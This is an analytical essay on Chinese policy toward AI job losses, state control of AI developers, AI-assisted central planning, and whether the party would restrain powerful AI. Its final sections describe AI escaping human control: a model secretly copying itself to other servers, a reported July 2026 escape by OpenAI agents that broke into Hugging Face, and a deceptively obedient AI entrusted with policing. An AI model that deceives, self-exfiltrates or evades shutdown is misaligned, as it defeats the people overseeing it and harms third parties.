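Chinese courts have repeatedly ruled in favour of workers whom companies dismissed to replace them with AI. 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) describes the case of Wei, a graphic designer who had worked at a Guangzhou company for more than three years when it abolished the post, saying AI could do the work. The company paid Wei about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice. Wei sued, and the district court awarded another 35,000 yuan. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award.

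Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. The judge, Chen Shiyuan, explained why this company could not use the rule:

- The change has to come from outside the company's control, like a forced relocation. Adopting AI was a business decision.
- The job has to be gone for good, with no reasonable way to keep the worker through training or a transfer. The company had created a new design post, so it still needed designers.
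- The employer has to discuss a change of job first. The company could prove only that it had discussed severance.

Chen said employers cannot pass the normal risks of new technology on to their staff. 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) reports that a worker dismissed on the grounds of AI replacement won double compensation.

These rulings do protect workers, but only for a short time. Wei received about 76,000 yuan in all, roughly nine months' pay if the 8,000 represents a month's wages, and the company kept whatever it saved from then on. The rulings don't help people whom companies never hire. Chen also refused to set a general rule, saying that courts must judge whether AI has irresistibly and unforeseeably replaced a particular job. Her reasoning relied partly on the company's continuing need for designers. Powerful AI would remove that need, so this part of the protection would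 fail.

One court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere in China. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that demand is growing for a comprehensive legal framework, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, said in May it was working on one. Pak (2026) finds in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers are still vulnerable because the economy is sluggish and the push to adopt AI comes from the top. The State Council's "AI+" policy encourages faster adoption in almost every industry between 2025 and 2035.

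#### The June employment plan and the July wage blueprint

On 17 June 2026 the State Council published its employment plan for 2026–2030. According to *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs* (Stan, 2026), the plan orders research into a system for monitoring how AI creates and destroys jobs, with early warnings where work is at risk. Stan calls the plan a political hedge, because the party regards a surge in unemployment as a threat to social stability. The plan also promises a fairer job market (Zou, 2026, *China to streamline its employment structure*) and prioritises steadier employment in labour-intensive industries (Huizhao Huang, 2026, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that aims to develop new AI-related jobs*), but none of these measures gives an income to people who have lost their jobs.

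The labour ministry's blueprint of 9 July comes closer to distributing wealth. It promises more collective wage bargaining in private firms, higher pay for frontline workers, a better procedure for adjusting minimum wages and research towards a minimum wage law (Li, 2026, *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions*). State firms are to restrain "excessively high earnings" but pay more for critical talent, which could narrow or widen their pay gaps. Collective bargaining would go through the official union, which can't call a strike. Raising wages is also a poor way to share AI's gains with people who no longer have a job.

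#### Cai Fang's proposals

The boldest ideas came from Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a vice-ministerial post. On 19 June he published an article on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the party school that trains senior officials. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) translates it.

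Cai expects AI to displace people first in jobs that need average skills and later in those that need the highest, while robots take over manual work. He thinks the resulting mismatch between people's skills and the available jobs may be irreversible. He proposes much more training and replacing minimum wages with living wages. He would also strengthen dibao, the means-tested allowance, by borrowing from the idea of a universal basic income, and give every old person the same residents' pension, whether or not they have paid in. In another article, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he also proposes hukou reform.

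Both the constitution and Xi's speeches tie benefits to work, and an unconditional pension would break that link. Cai presented it as an answer to Xi's own call to explore paths to common prosperity. His article is not policy, but its place on that front page shows the party is willing to let its future leaders read the case for unconditional benefits. The article is the best recent evidence for the hopeful view, but it is rather modest evidence because the party often airs ideas it does not adopt.

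#### The 18 tasks of October

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises guidelines that the State Council's General Office issued on 23 October. Most of the guidelines' 18 tasks concern creating jobs, training people and monitoring risks. One is to improve social security for gig workers and others in flexible employment, and another is to refine "income distribution mechanisms" to suit AI. Xinhua does not explain what the mechanisms are.

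*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects, and to urge companies to give affected workers notice and help with the transition. The summary published with the article also mentions an "unemployment buffer period", and notes that the plan does not specify who will fund the buffer period, retraining or income support.

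Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, points to an instruction for local governments to be careful about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI, to minimise disruption to workers. He thinks this is the first time a body with this much authority has called so clearly for slower adoption, but he finds that overall policy still strongly favours spreading AI.

### What is binding and what is not

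| Measure in 2026 | Force | What a displaced worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou ruling | binding on the parties, under existing labour law | a single payment, up to about double the usual severance |
| Employment plan, 17 June | instruction to officials | nothing directly, since it covers research, monitoring and job creation |
| Cai Fang's article, 19 June | none | nothing unless the government adopts his ideas |
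| Wage blueprint, 9 July | instruction to labour officials | nothing directly, though those who find work may earn more |
| The 18 tasks, 23 October | instruction to officials, request to companies | possibly notice, retraining and a buffer period, with no stated funding |

Guidelines carry more weight with Chinese officials than the word suggests, because the party controls promotions and ignoring a priority may hurt an official's career. A local government that takes the October document seriously could delay a company's AI project. But a worker who gets no notice or retraining cannot sue under the guidelines. The only enforceable rights in the table come from a 2008 labour law, which legislators wrote without AI in mind.

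Nearly all of these measures aim to keep people in work or get them back into it. That is sensible while AI replaces some jobs and creates others. If AI could do most work as well as people, these measures would no longer be enough, because people would need an income that does not depend on a job. Only Cai has proposed anything like this, and the government has not taken it up.

### Who would pay

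Many of the Chinese economists whose views Farquharson surveys are unsure whether the state has the revenue to fund either broader social security or mass retraining. One proposal is for "skills accounts" that the state, employers and employees would all pay into. Most plans for better social security rely on value-added tax, which takes a larger share of income from poor households. Some economists discuss a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but worry that it would discourage companies from modernising.

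They also worry that reform will come too slowly to stop a downward spiral. Companies facing weak demand use AI to cut staff, the dismissed workers spend less, and demand weakens further, which gives other companies a reason to cut staff too. One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years, long enough for falling prices to become entrenched first. The spiral is also a reason to expect some sharing, because giving households cash would interrupt it and help the companies that sell to them. But the government has had the same reason to support consumption for years and has mostly preferred to support producers.

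AI could not fund much at present. Xinhua puts China's core AI industry at just over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. A 10% levy on all of that would have raised about 120 billion yuan, or some 86 yuan per person, and covered about an eighth of the cost of a rural pension of 620 yuan a month. So the lack of an AI dividend in 2026 is weak evidence about whether China will have one when AI earns fifty times as much. Funding will be a real problem for the next few years, but the problem would largely disappear if powerful AI made the economy several times larger.

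### Policies that would favour each prediction

*Position* argues that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The laws China does or does not pass while it still needs its workers would therefore be especially good evidence of whether it intends to share the wealth. The most useful signs are policies that a government would probably adopt if it intended to share the money and probably would not if it intended to keep it.

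| Policy | Favours sharing | Favours the state and its companies keeping the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' pension | a law that raises it to the rural dibao line on a fixed timetable, without contributions | rises of about 20 yuan a year while revenue grows quickly |
| Tax on AI profits | the money goes to individuals by right | the money goes to industrial funds, or AI companies get exemptions |
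| State shareholdings | citizens or the residents' pension fund receive dividends | state firms reinvest nearly everything |
| Unemployment buffer period | central funding, open to migrants and gig workers | local funding, limited to people with formal jobs |
| Hukou | big cities give migrants full benefits | migrants who lose their jobs have to rely on their home villages |

The budget that the legislature will consider in March 2027 offers an early test, since it could include money for the buffer period. Social spending as a share of GDP will be a better guide than the amount in yuan, because that amount would rise in a booming economy even if the state kept nearly all the gains. More frequent talk of common prosperity would mean little, because leaders have used the phrase both when they spent generously and when they didn't. Donations by technology companies would also mean little, since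 companies can stop giving as soon as officials stop asking.

Whether China's leaders share AI wealth out of conviction or fear of unrest, their policies will look alike at first, but who gets paid should differ. A leadership worried about unrest would start with unemployed graduates and laid-off city workers, who can hold large protests in cities like Shanghai, and might cut their benefits once AI had made policing easier. A leadership that believed in common prosperity would also pay elderly farmers, who can't threaten it, and would keep paying them.

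## Would powerful AI bring more state command over companies and markets?

China's government could share out AI's profits most easily if it owned the companies that earned them. How likely it is to own them depends on which label fits China. If China has a communist command economy, or is returning to one, the state would own the leading AI developers or be taking them over, and ministries would tell them what to build. If China is state capitalist, private owners would keep the companies while officials steered them with credit, subsidies and minority stakes. If China is party-state capitalist, officials would steer companies in the same way, but the party would also discipline a company that threatened its control, even if this slowed growth.

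Simon Chan defends the communist forecast in a South China Morning Post opinion article, *What AI development might look like in China’s socialist system*. Chan points out that the state kept control of "production resources" such as energy, telecoms and railways throughout the market reforms. If AI becomes such a resource, Chan suggests, government-sponsored laboratories could turn into state-owned enterprises. Grünberg made the party-state capitalist forecast in 2021, in *Party-state capitalism under Xi*. Grünberg thought China unlikely to nationalise Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei, but expected the party to tolerate their dominance only while they actively aligned themselves with its politics.

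### Who owns the AI developers

DeepSeek, the private company whose chatbot drew wide attention in early 2025, took its first outside money in June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share himself, and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Ben Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence.

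DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in a second round in October, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's summary of *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* in The Information. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. Across both rounds, the state supplied about 19% and technology companies about 42%.

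These are shares of the money raised, so they don't show how much of DeepSeek the state owns or controls. In the first round, every outside investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang held, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless the company listed earlier. If the state firms that joined in October accepted the same terms, they bought a claim on DeepSeek's profits but no vote on how Liang runs it. A special management share does the reverse, giving the state a say in how a company is run but little claim on its profits.

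The rise from 2% to 27% within months still fits the communist forecast better than no change would have. But DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through, because the price of Nvidia's chips kept rising and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. A Chinese company that suddenly needs twice as much money will probably ask state institutions for some of it, whatever the state's plans for the industry.

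The older companies look much the same. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), examined the 15 companies that the science ministry named as "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. In December 2024 state bodies owned 6.17% of them on average. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and six others had no state equity. The surveillance-camera maker Hikvision had 41.6%, and without it the average falls to 3.6%. (The paper's text counts three companies with state equity, but its table shows five.)

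These figures understate the state's presence because they mostly cover parent companies and leave out the small stakes that the state's internet fund holds in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The list is also old, and it omits DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, all private developers of leading models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that when officials wrote the 2017 national AI plan, they thought of AI mainly as applications such as surveillance and speech recognition, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. State planning helped to build the industry, but it did not pick these companies in advance.

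### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim argue that China's AI industry does not run on orders from Beijing. They use company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents to describe three roles the state plays in its dealings with private AI companies.

As an investor, the state usually has a minority stake and a voice on long-term plans. China Mobile owns about 12% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, nominates a director, and has a seat on a committee that advises on strategy and large investments. But it has agreed not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. The insurer Ping An has a similar committee that includes the party secretary of a state investment company. Ping An reported that it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign of influence, though a committee would have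 the same record if it suggested only what managers already wanted.

The state has ties with the founders of companies in which it owns no stake. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Each side can influence the other. Robin Li of Baidu used his seat to propose rules that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, which Baidu makes.

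When the state acts as regulator, the study finds, Beijing sets the goals and local governments mostly pursue them by offering companies money. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research and the training of AI models. Guizhou, a poor province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, attracted data centres from Tencent and Alibaba Cloud with cheap electricity and land. Officials win promotion partly by showing growth and new technology, so cities compete for the same companies, and a company that dislikes one city's terms can try another.

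Local governments also compete by relaxing or postponing rules. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law specified who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian and prompted new questions about safety and insurance.

When the Chinese state buys AI, it gives companies less than many scholars have assumed. Beraja and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest leads officials to buy more facial-recognition AI, that these purchases reduce later unrest, and that the contracts also spur innovation. Researchers have usually attributed the innovation to companies' access to government surveillance data. But Cheng and Lim examined a contract in which the railway police required the facial-recognition company Yitu to hand over the source code it had written for the project, return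 all the data and delete its own copies. They suggest that companies innovate because they are paid to customise their products. This is consistent with the finding that the contracts spur innovation.

The study gives good reasons to doubt that officials direct AI companies day to day. But it can't show that persuasion outweighs command overall, because cities publish their subsidies, while an official's phone call to a chief executive leaves no document. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that they can't capture every channel of influence. An offer of money is also more persuasive when it comes from a government that could close the company.

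### Sales, travel and exports

Commands are much easier to find where companies, staff or technology might leave the country, and these come from Beijing.

Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, came from a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After an American-led funding round in 2025, the company laid off its staff in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), China's main planning agency then ordered Meta to undo the purchase to stop American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Meta was complying by August. In *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*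 (2026), the state-run China Daily called this a "rare unwinding" of a cross-border deal.

Governments of all kinds block sales of technology on security grounds. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. The Manus order is therefore weak evidence for any of the three labels, although moving to Singapore notably did not put the company out of Beijing's reach.

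Through travel rules, China has in effect begun to treat some employees of private companies like those of its own strategic enterprises, without buying the companies. It has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and the executives of state firms. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also needed approval, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that a regulation that took effect on 15 September lets officials bar people from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security". Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised the report, adds that officials plan to lengthen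 the list of people who need permission.

In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that the controls would apply to transfers of a model itself, for example to a foreign company that wants to run it on its own servers, but not to people abroad who use a Chinese model through a website or app. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

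Companies in China have had to follow rules on AI-generated content since August 2023. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes measures that require this content to reflect "Core Socialist Values" and avoid disrupting the economic or social order. Providers must monitor what their models produce, and often have to register their systems and submit to audits of their algorithms. Despite the name, the rule has little to do with socialism as an economic system. The party's official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. None of them concerns who owns the means of production, so a privately owned chatbot can comply.

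| Evidence from 2023–26 | State ownership (communist) | Steering with money (state capitalist) | Discipline for the party's sake (party-state capitalist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and private investors control most leading developers | against | for | for |
| State investors supply 27% of DeepSeek's second round | weakly for | for | for |
| Cities compete with subsidies, land and cheap power | little either way | for | little either way |
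| Beijing undoes the sale of Manus | little either way | little either way | weakly for |
| AI staff, and some of their families, need approval to travel | little either way | weakly against | for |
| Generated content must reflect official values | little either way | little either way | for |

The communist forecast fits the evidence worst. The other two both fit the ownership of the companies, and party-state capitalism also accounts for the controls on content and travel. But its advantage over ordinary state capitalism is smaller than it looks in the table, because a state that wanted only to build up its industry might also try to keep its engineers and inventions at home. The content rules are better evidence for party-state capitalism, because they make chatbots more expensive to run and less useful, which a government interested only in growth would have no reason to do.

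#### Would the party keep its hands off powerful AI?

The current owners of China's AI companies may not be the owners once AI is powerful. Cheng and Lim give two main reasons why the state avoids controlling stakes. A company without much state ownership attracts less suspicion and fewer sanctions abroad, and private managers decide faster. The first reason weakens if the United States restricts Chinese AI companies whoever owns them. The second weakens if AI systems do most of the research and a founder's judgement matters less. A founder who controlled an AI that could do most human work would also be a more serious rival to the party than Jack Ma was.

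However, the party could deal with that threat without owning the company. It can already stop a sale, keep the staff in the country and order changes to a model. Nationalisation would also give it the profits and better knowledge of what the company was doing, but a director or party cell could supply much of that knowledge. Powerful AI will therefore probably bring tighter political control over its developers, but outright state ownership is less certain.

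### The argument over central planning

Controlling a few AI companies is far easier than planning an economy, which would require officials to decide what every company makes and who gets it. Economists have argued since 1920 over whether such planning can work, in a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate over central planning by arguing that planners cannot compare costs without prices. Suppose a planner can power a data centre in two ways. One needs 10,000 tonnes of copper and 100 years of engineers' work, and the other needs 2,000 tonnes and 300 years. Tonnes cannot be added to years, so without prices the planner cannot tell which method uses up less of what society values. If copper costs $10,000 a tonne and a year of an engineer's work costs $200,000, the first method costs $120 million and the second $80 million,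 so the second is cheaper. If copper cost $4,000 a tonne, they would cost $60 million and $68 million, and the first would be cheaper.

Mises argued that prices for goods like copper and machines come from owners bidding against one another. Each bid reflects what the bidder could earn by using the copper. A state that owns all the copper never bids for it, so it never finds out what it gives up by putting copper into a data centre.

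Oskar Lange, the Polish economist who proposed the social dividend, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for copper and tell the managers of state factories to keep costs as low as possible at that price. If copper ran short, the board would raise the price, and if it piled up, the board would lower it. People would still choose their own jobs and buy what they liked in shops. Lange's proposal shows that Mises overstated his case if he meant that a socialist economy could not have meaningful prices at all.

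Friedrich Hayek, Mises's former colleague in Vienna, then put more weight on knowledge. A foreman knows a machine is about to fail, and a shopkeeper notices customers have stopped asking for a product. Such knowledge is local and soon out of date, and people often can't put it into words. In a market they act on it anyway, and prices pass on the part that others need. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and factories use less of it without having heard of the flood. An article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, IMF (2025), similarly distinguishes processing data from gathering it. According to the article, Soviet planners coped with standardised production but faltered when technology was changing, because they had no benchmark for judging a factory.

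In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second, and that the market looked like an old-fashioned calculating device. In the simplest version, the equations are:

x = Ax + d

Here x lists how much of each good to produce and d lists what households and the government want. The matrix A records how much of each good goes into making one unit of every other, so Ax is what industry uses up. Solving for a million goods by the standard method takes somewhat under 10¹⁸ operations, which the largest supercomputers can do in about a second, so Lange was roughly right about the arithmetic. But A has a trillion entries. Most are zero, because most goods aren't used to make most others, but someone has to find out the rest and correct them whenever a factory changes its methods. Someone also has to find out what people want, to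 fill in d. Hayek's objection is about getting the information in A and d, so a faster computer doesn't answer it.

In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to build Cybersyn, a system for collecting this kind of information. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes a design in which factories would send production data to a central network and planners would follow the economy from a room full of screens. A military coup overthrew the government in 1973, before anyone could learn whether the system worked.

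### Could AI plan an economy?

Jack Ma revived the idea in 2016. He predicted that over the next thirty years "the planned economy will become increasingly large", because data would work like an X-ray machine for the world economy and might reveal the market's invisible hand. Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* quotes the speech and replies that Ma's companies have records only of past purchases, which cannot predict what people will want. That claim is too strong, since Alibaba predicts demand from past purchases every day. The article's better objection is that those records show people choosing between goods at market prices, so planners who abolished the market would lose the data Ma was relying on.

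Two years later, Feng Xiang went further in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, the essay that warned of "data billionaires". He argues that no private company should have exclusive ownership of cutting-edge AI, just as none should own nuclear weapons. He adds that if AI can allocate resources through data and feedback, "a planned economy that actually works" might at last be possible. Quillette's *AI and the End of Capitalism* (2022) replies that Feng worries about the market power of AI's owners but ignores the coercive power of a political monopoly, which can jail people who propose other policies. Feng's two conclusions also don't depend on each other. A state could own every AI laboratory and leave the rest of the economy to the market, or it could use privately built AI to plan.

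Oscar Delaney makes the claim more cautiously, suggesting that a superintelligent AI could for the first time make central planning competitive with the market at processing information. He thinks planning might still be less efficient but would probably avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a similar possibility in Project Syndicate in 2023 as a challenge to Hayek, since AI can absorb and organise huge amounts of data.

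How well central planning with AI works depends first on whether the planner can learn what people want. An AI could ask all 1.4 billion people in China and remember their answers better than any ministry. But people can say they want a larger flat without giving up anything else, as they would have to if they were paying for it. The planner could instead give people money and let them shop, as the economist Oskar Lange proposed, and learn a good deal from what sold out. It would still know little about demand for products that don't exist yet. In a market, thousands of companies can bet their investors' money on different guesses about what will sell, and most of them lose it. A planner could fund many guesses too, but officials find it hard to keep paying for projects they expect to fail.

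People also have to report truthfully. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 motors a year, and next year's target depends on this year's output. The manager has good reason to make 900 and claim that is the limit. An AI with access to the factory's cameras and electricity meter could catch many such lies, which would be its biggest improvement on Soviet planning. But managers could also use AI to produce convincing false records. One reader of Delaney's essay proposed the neater solution of having copies of a single AI run all the factories. Copies with the same goals would have no reason to deceive one another.

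Leaders could still reject accurate information. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests because their superiors demanded them, and in 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. China's leaders needed honesty more than better calculation. An AI planner would prevent a repetition only if it gave leaders unwelcome information and they did not shut it off. Delaney is right that better information makes such a disaster less likely, but he assumes that leaders would use it.

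The third difficulty is complexity, which Delaney raised himself. An AI that could run today's economy might be unable to run the economy of its own time, because companies would be using AI to invent products and change their methods faster. With ten times as many goods, the matrix A has a hundred times as many entries, and the standard solution takes a thousand times as long. The planner's computers would improve too, so planning would not necessarily fail, but showing that an AI of 2026 could have planned the economy of 1970 would not settle the matter. Delaney doubted that anyone could know in advance which system would be more efficient.

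Even some Chinese Marxists want to keep markets. Wang and Li, in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, propose a "plan-oriented market economy" for the information age, and Feng at one point mentions a "planned market economy". Such a system might use AI to decide where to build power stations, data centres and railways, which the state already plans, and leave shops and restaurants to the market. According to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, Cheng Shi, an economist at the international arm of a state bank, calls the state's ability to coordinate capital China's greatest advantage in AI, which leans in this direction.

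AI could also increase the state's power over companies without central planning. An AI that read every invoice, tax return and loan application would give the party, at low cost, much of the knowledge it now gets from party cells and small stakes in companies. Officials could then leave prices and production to the market and intervene wherever they saw a political risk. Party-state capitalism makes this more likely than a return to the planned economy, and it could work even if Hayek was right that planners can't replace market prices.

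### Does party rule hold back an AI revolution?

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, two economists at Stanford, argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026) that state command will keep China from winning the AI revolution. They say party rule can produce spectacular single successes such as DeepSeek, as Soviet rule produced the Sputnik satellite, but an industrial revolution needs a long series of inventions that build on one another. That takes secure property rights, independent courts, investors who take risks and customers who can pay, and they observe that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism.

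Guo and Xu argue that American companies will pay for machines that save labour because American wages are high. China has weak demand from households, too many factories and falling prices. They blame these problems on a state that controls key resources and so limits what households earn and what entrepreneurs can do. Automation, they argue, would not cure these problems and might make them worse. By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. They add that government borrowing to close the gap increases China's debts.

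History supports Guo and Xu much better on property than on democracy. Britain had its industrial revolution when fewer than one adult in ten could vote, and Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914 under an emperor who chose its governments. But both countries had fairly secure property rights and working courts.

China's record in AI since Guo and Xu wrote also counts against their argument. Asia Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding benchmark in the summer of 2026. China's best models remain some months behind the strongest American ones, but several competing private companies make them, which doesn't look like a one-off state success such as Sputnik. Developers around the world have turned to Chinese models because they are cheaper, so the companies are not limited to weak demand at home. About four-fifths of the money DeepSeek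 raised came from investors other than the state, although Guo and Xu say the state funnels capital into its own projects.

Guo and Xu could answer that good models don't amount to an industrial revolution until the rest of the economy uses them. Evidence on how well China spreads new technology is mixed. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding found that China had been slow to spread earlier digital technologies and was short of skilled workers. An article in interest.co.nz argues that the Chinese state is unusually good at getting cheap technology into factories, but that this leads to bad investments and overcapacity. The article also argues that if the gains from AI come mainly from wide use, America could build the best models and still lose.

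China's shortage of chips comes mainly from American export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory, not from party rule. During the four months of DeepSeek's second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, over five times the price in most countries. A democratic China under the same controls would also be short of chips, so the shortage is poor evidence about the effects of its political system.

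Guo and Xu's argument may yet prove right about property rights. The founders of Manus moved their company abroad and sold it, but a Chinese agency cancelled the sale. Anyone starting an AI company in China now knows that they may be unable to find a foreign buyer, and that if they succeed, their family could lose the freedom to travel. Bloomberg's report on the travel rules suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Today's leading companies grew up before these rules, so their success is not evidence that the rules are harmless. If the rules do drive founders away, the damage will appear over the next several years as fewer new companies in China.

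## Would the Chinese state be cautious with powerful AI, at home and abroad?

China may lose some of its best founders because of the party's travel rules, and its leaders seem willing to accept that loss for the sake of control. Some people who fear that a superhuman AI will escape its developers find this reassuring. They suspect that rulers so intent on control would stop such an AI sooner than a government that leaves the matter to companies.

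### The argument from fear

In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the party wants to preserve its power as well as survive. Its leaders may reject a public health measure that would save lives if it would also make scientists more independent, even when they could survive the change politically.

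Shih expects the same attitude to AI. By his account, Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier then in charge of science and technology, said at Davos that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Leaders fear that an enemy abroad, or someone inside the party, will use AI to take power from them, so they want a way to stop everything. Shih predicted that they would place people in agencies and companies that use AI, with the job of stopping it if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had someone who could shut things down, but he inferred this from the teams that do so at China's big internet companies.

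The interview changed the mind of a LessWrong user, who posted an essay in June 2026 asking whether a Chinese victory in the AI race would be much worse than an American one. Some AI developers promise "a country of geniuses in a datacentre", and the user thought the party would naturally see such a country as an invader. On this view, people who are more cynical about the party's love of power have more reason to trust it to stop a rogue AI.

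The argument relies on Leninist rule, not on who owns the factories. It would have applied equally to China under Mao's planned economy or to Taiwan under the Nationalist Party in the 1960s, but it would not apply to a socialist government that could be voted out of office.

Shih's own example shows a gap in the argument. Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug, and Shih imagined an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could delete it. Censors can see forbidden videos, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a model had copied itself to another company's servers, since a capable model would try to hide that. Shih also mostly describes fear of people who use AI against the party. The obvious remedy is to control who can use AI, which does not require building it more slowly.

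### Why fear might not slow AI down

Suppose that China's leaders care only about keeping power and must decide whether to stop a dangerous AI project. Let *p* be the chance that continuing costs them power, because the AI escapes or an enemy uses it. Let *q* be the chance that stopping costs them power, because the United States gets powerful AI first and uses it to dominate China. They should stop if

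*p* > *q*

How much they value power drops out, because they could lose it either way. Leaders who put *p* at 5% and *q* at 10% would carry on, however obsessed with power they were. (The comparison also leaves out the money that AI could earn, which is a further reason to continue.)

Rivalry with the United States raises *q*. Shih said that beating the Americans in technology matters a great deal to Xi personally. When DeepSeek became famous, Xi met its founder, and Chinese companies adopted its model as fast as they could. Shih saw no contradiction between this ambition and caution, because the party wants both the technology and ways to restrain it. But the party may have to choose between them if those restraints work only by slowing China down.

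Leaders will act on the value of *p* they believe, and their subordinates have reasons to understate it. The June essay cites Chernobyl and predicts that an official posted to an AI company would ignore a fault or patch it superficially, since nobody wants to be the troublemaker who delayed the race. This seems more likely given Shih's description of Chinese politics, in which Xi has moved decisions into small groups where nearly everyone else is his junior and nobody dares to argue with him. Experts do have ways to reach the leadership, and people who have lectured to the Politburo told Shih that the questions afterwards are unscripted. So a warning could get through, though one-man rule makes that unreliable. If Xi believed the warning, hardly anyone could delay the shutdown.

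An engineer who saw a problem would also have to report it privately. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new virus. Grunewald, commenting on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, argued that censorship makes the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions or "warning shots", meaning accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. In the United States, voters, courts, journalists and non-profits can oppose a dangerous project or an attempt to seize power with AI.

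Another commenter replied that the two countries are equally opaque, because leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. This is a fair point about research, but it is weaker when applied to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face spoke publicly about the attack. A Chinese company in the same position would have to consider whether officials wanted the public to know.

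The party's love of power also gives it reasons to want more AI. Local officials already buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and one reader of the June essay suggested that AI might enforce loyalty within the party better than people can. A party with these motives would stop AI it distrusted and speed up AI it thought obedient. The most dangerous case would be an AI that only seemed obedient, because the party might put it in charge of the police, the censors and party personnel files.

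The party's fear of losing power is a good reason to expect it to build ways to shut AI down, but a much weaker reason to expect it to develop AI slowly or to know when to shut it down.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese regulators have considered AI escaping human control since at least 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework from September 2024, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversaw. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "preventing loss of control".

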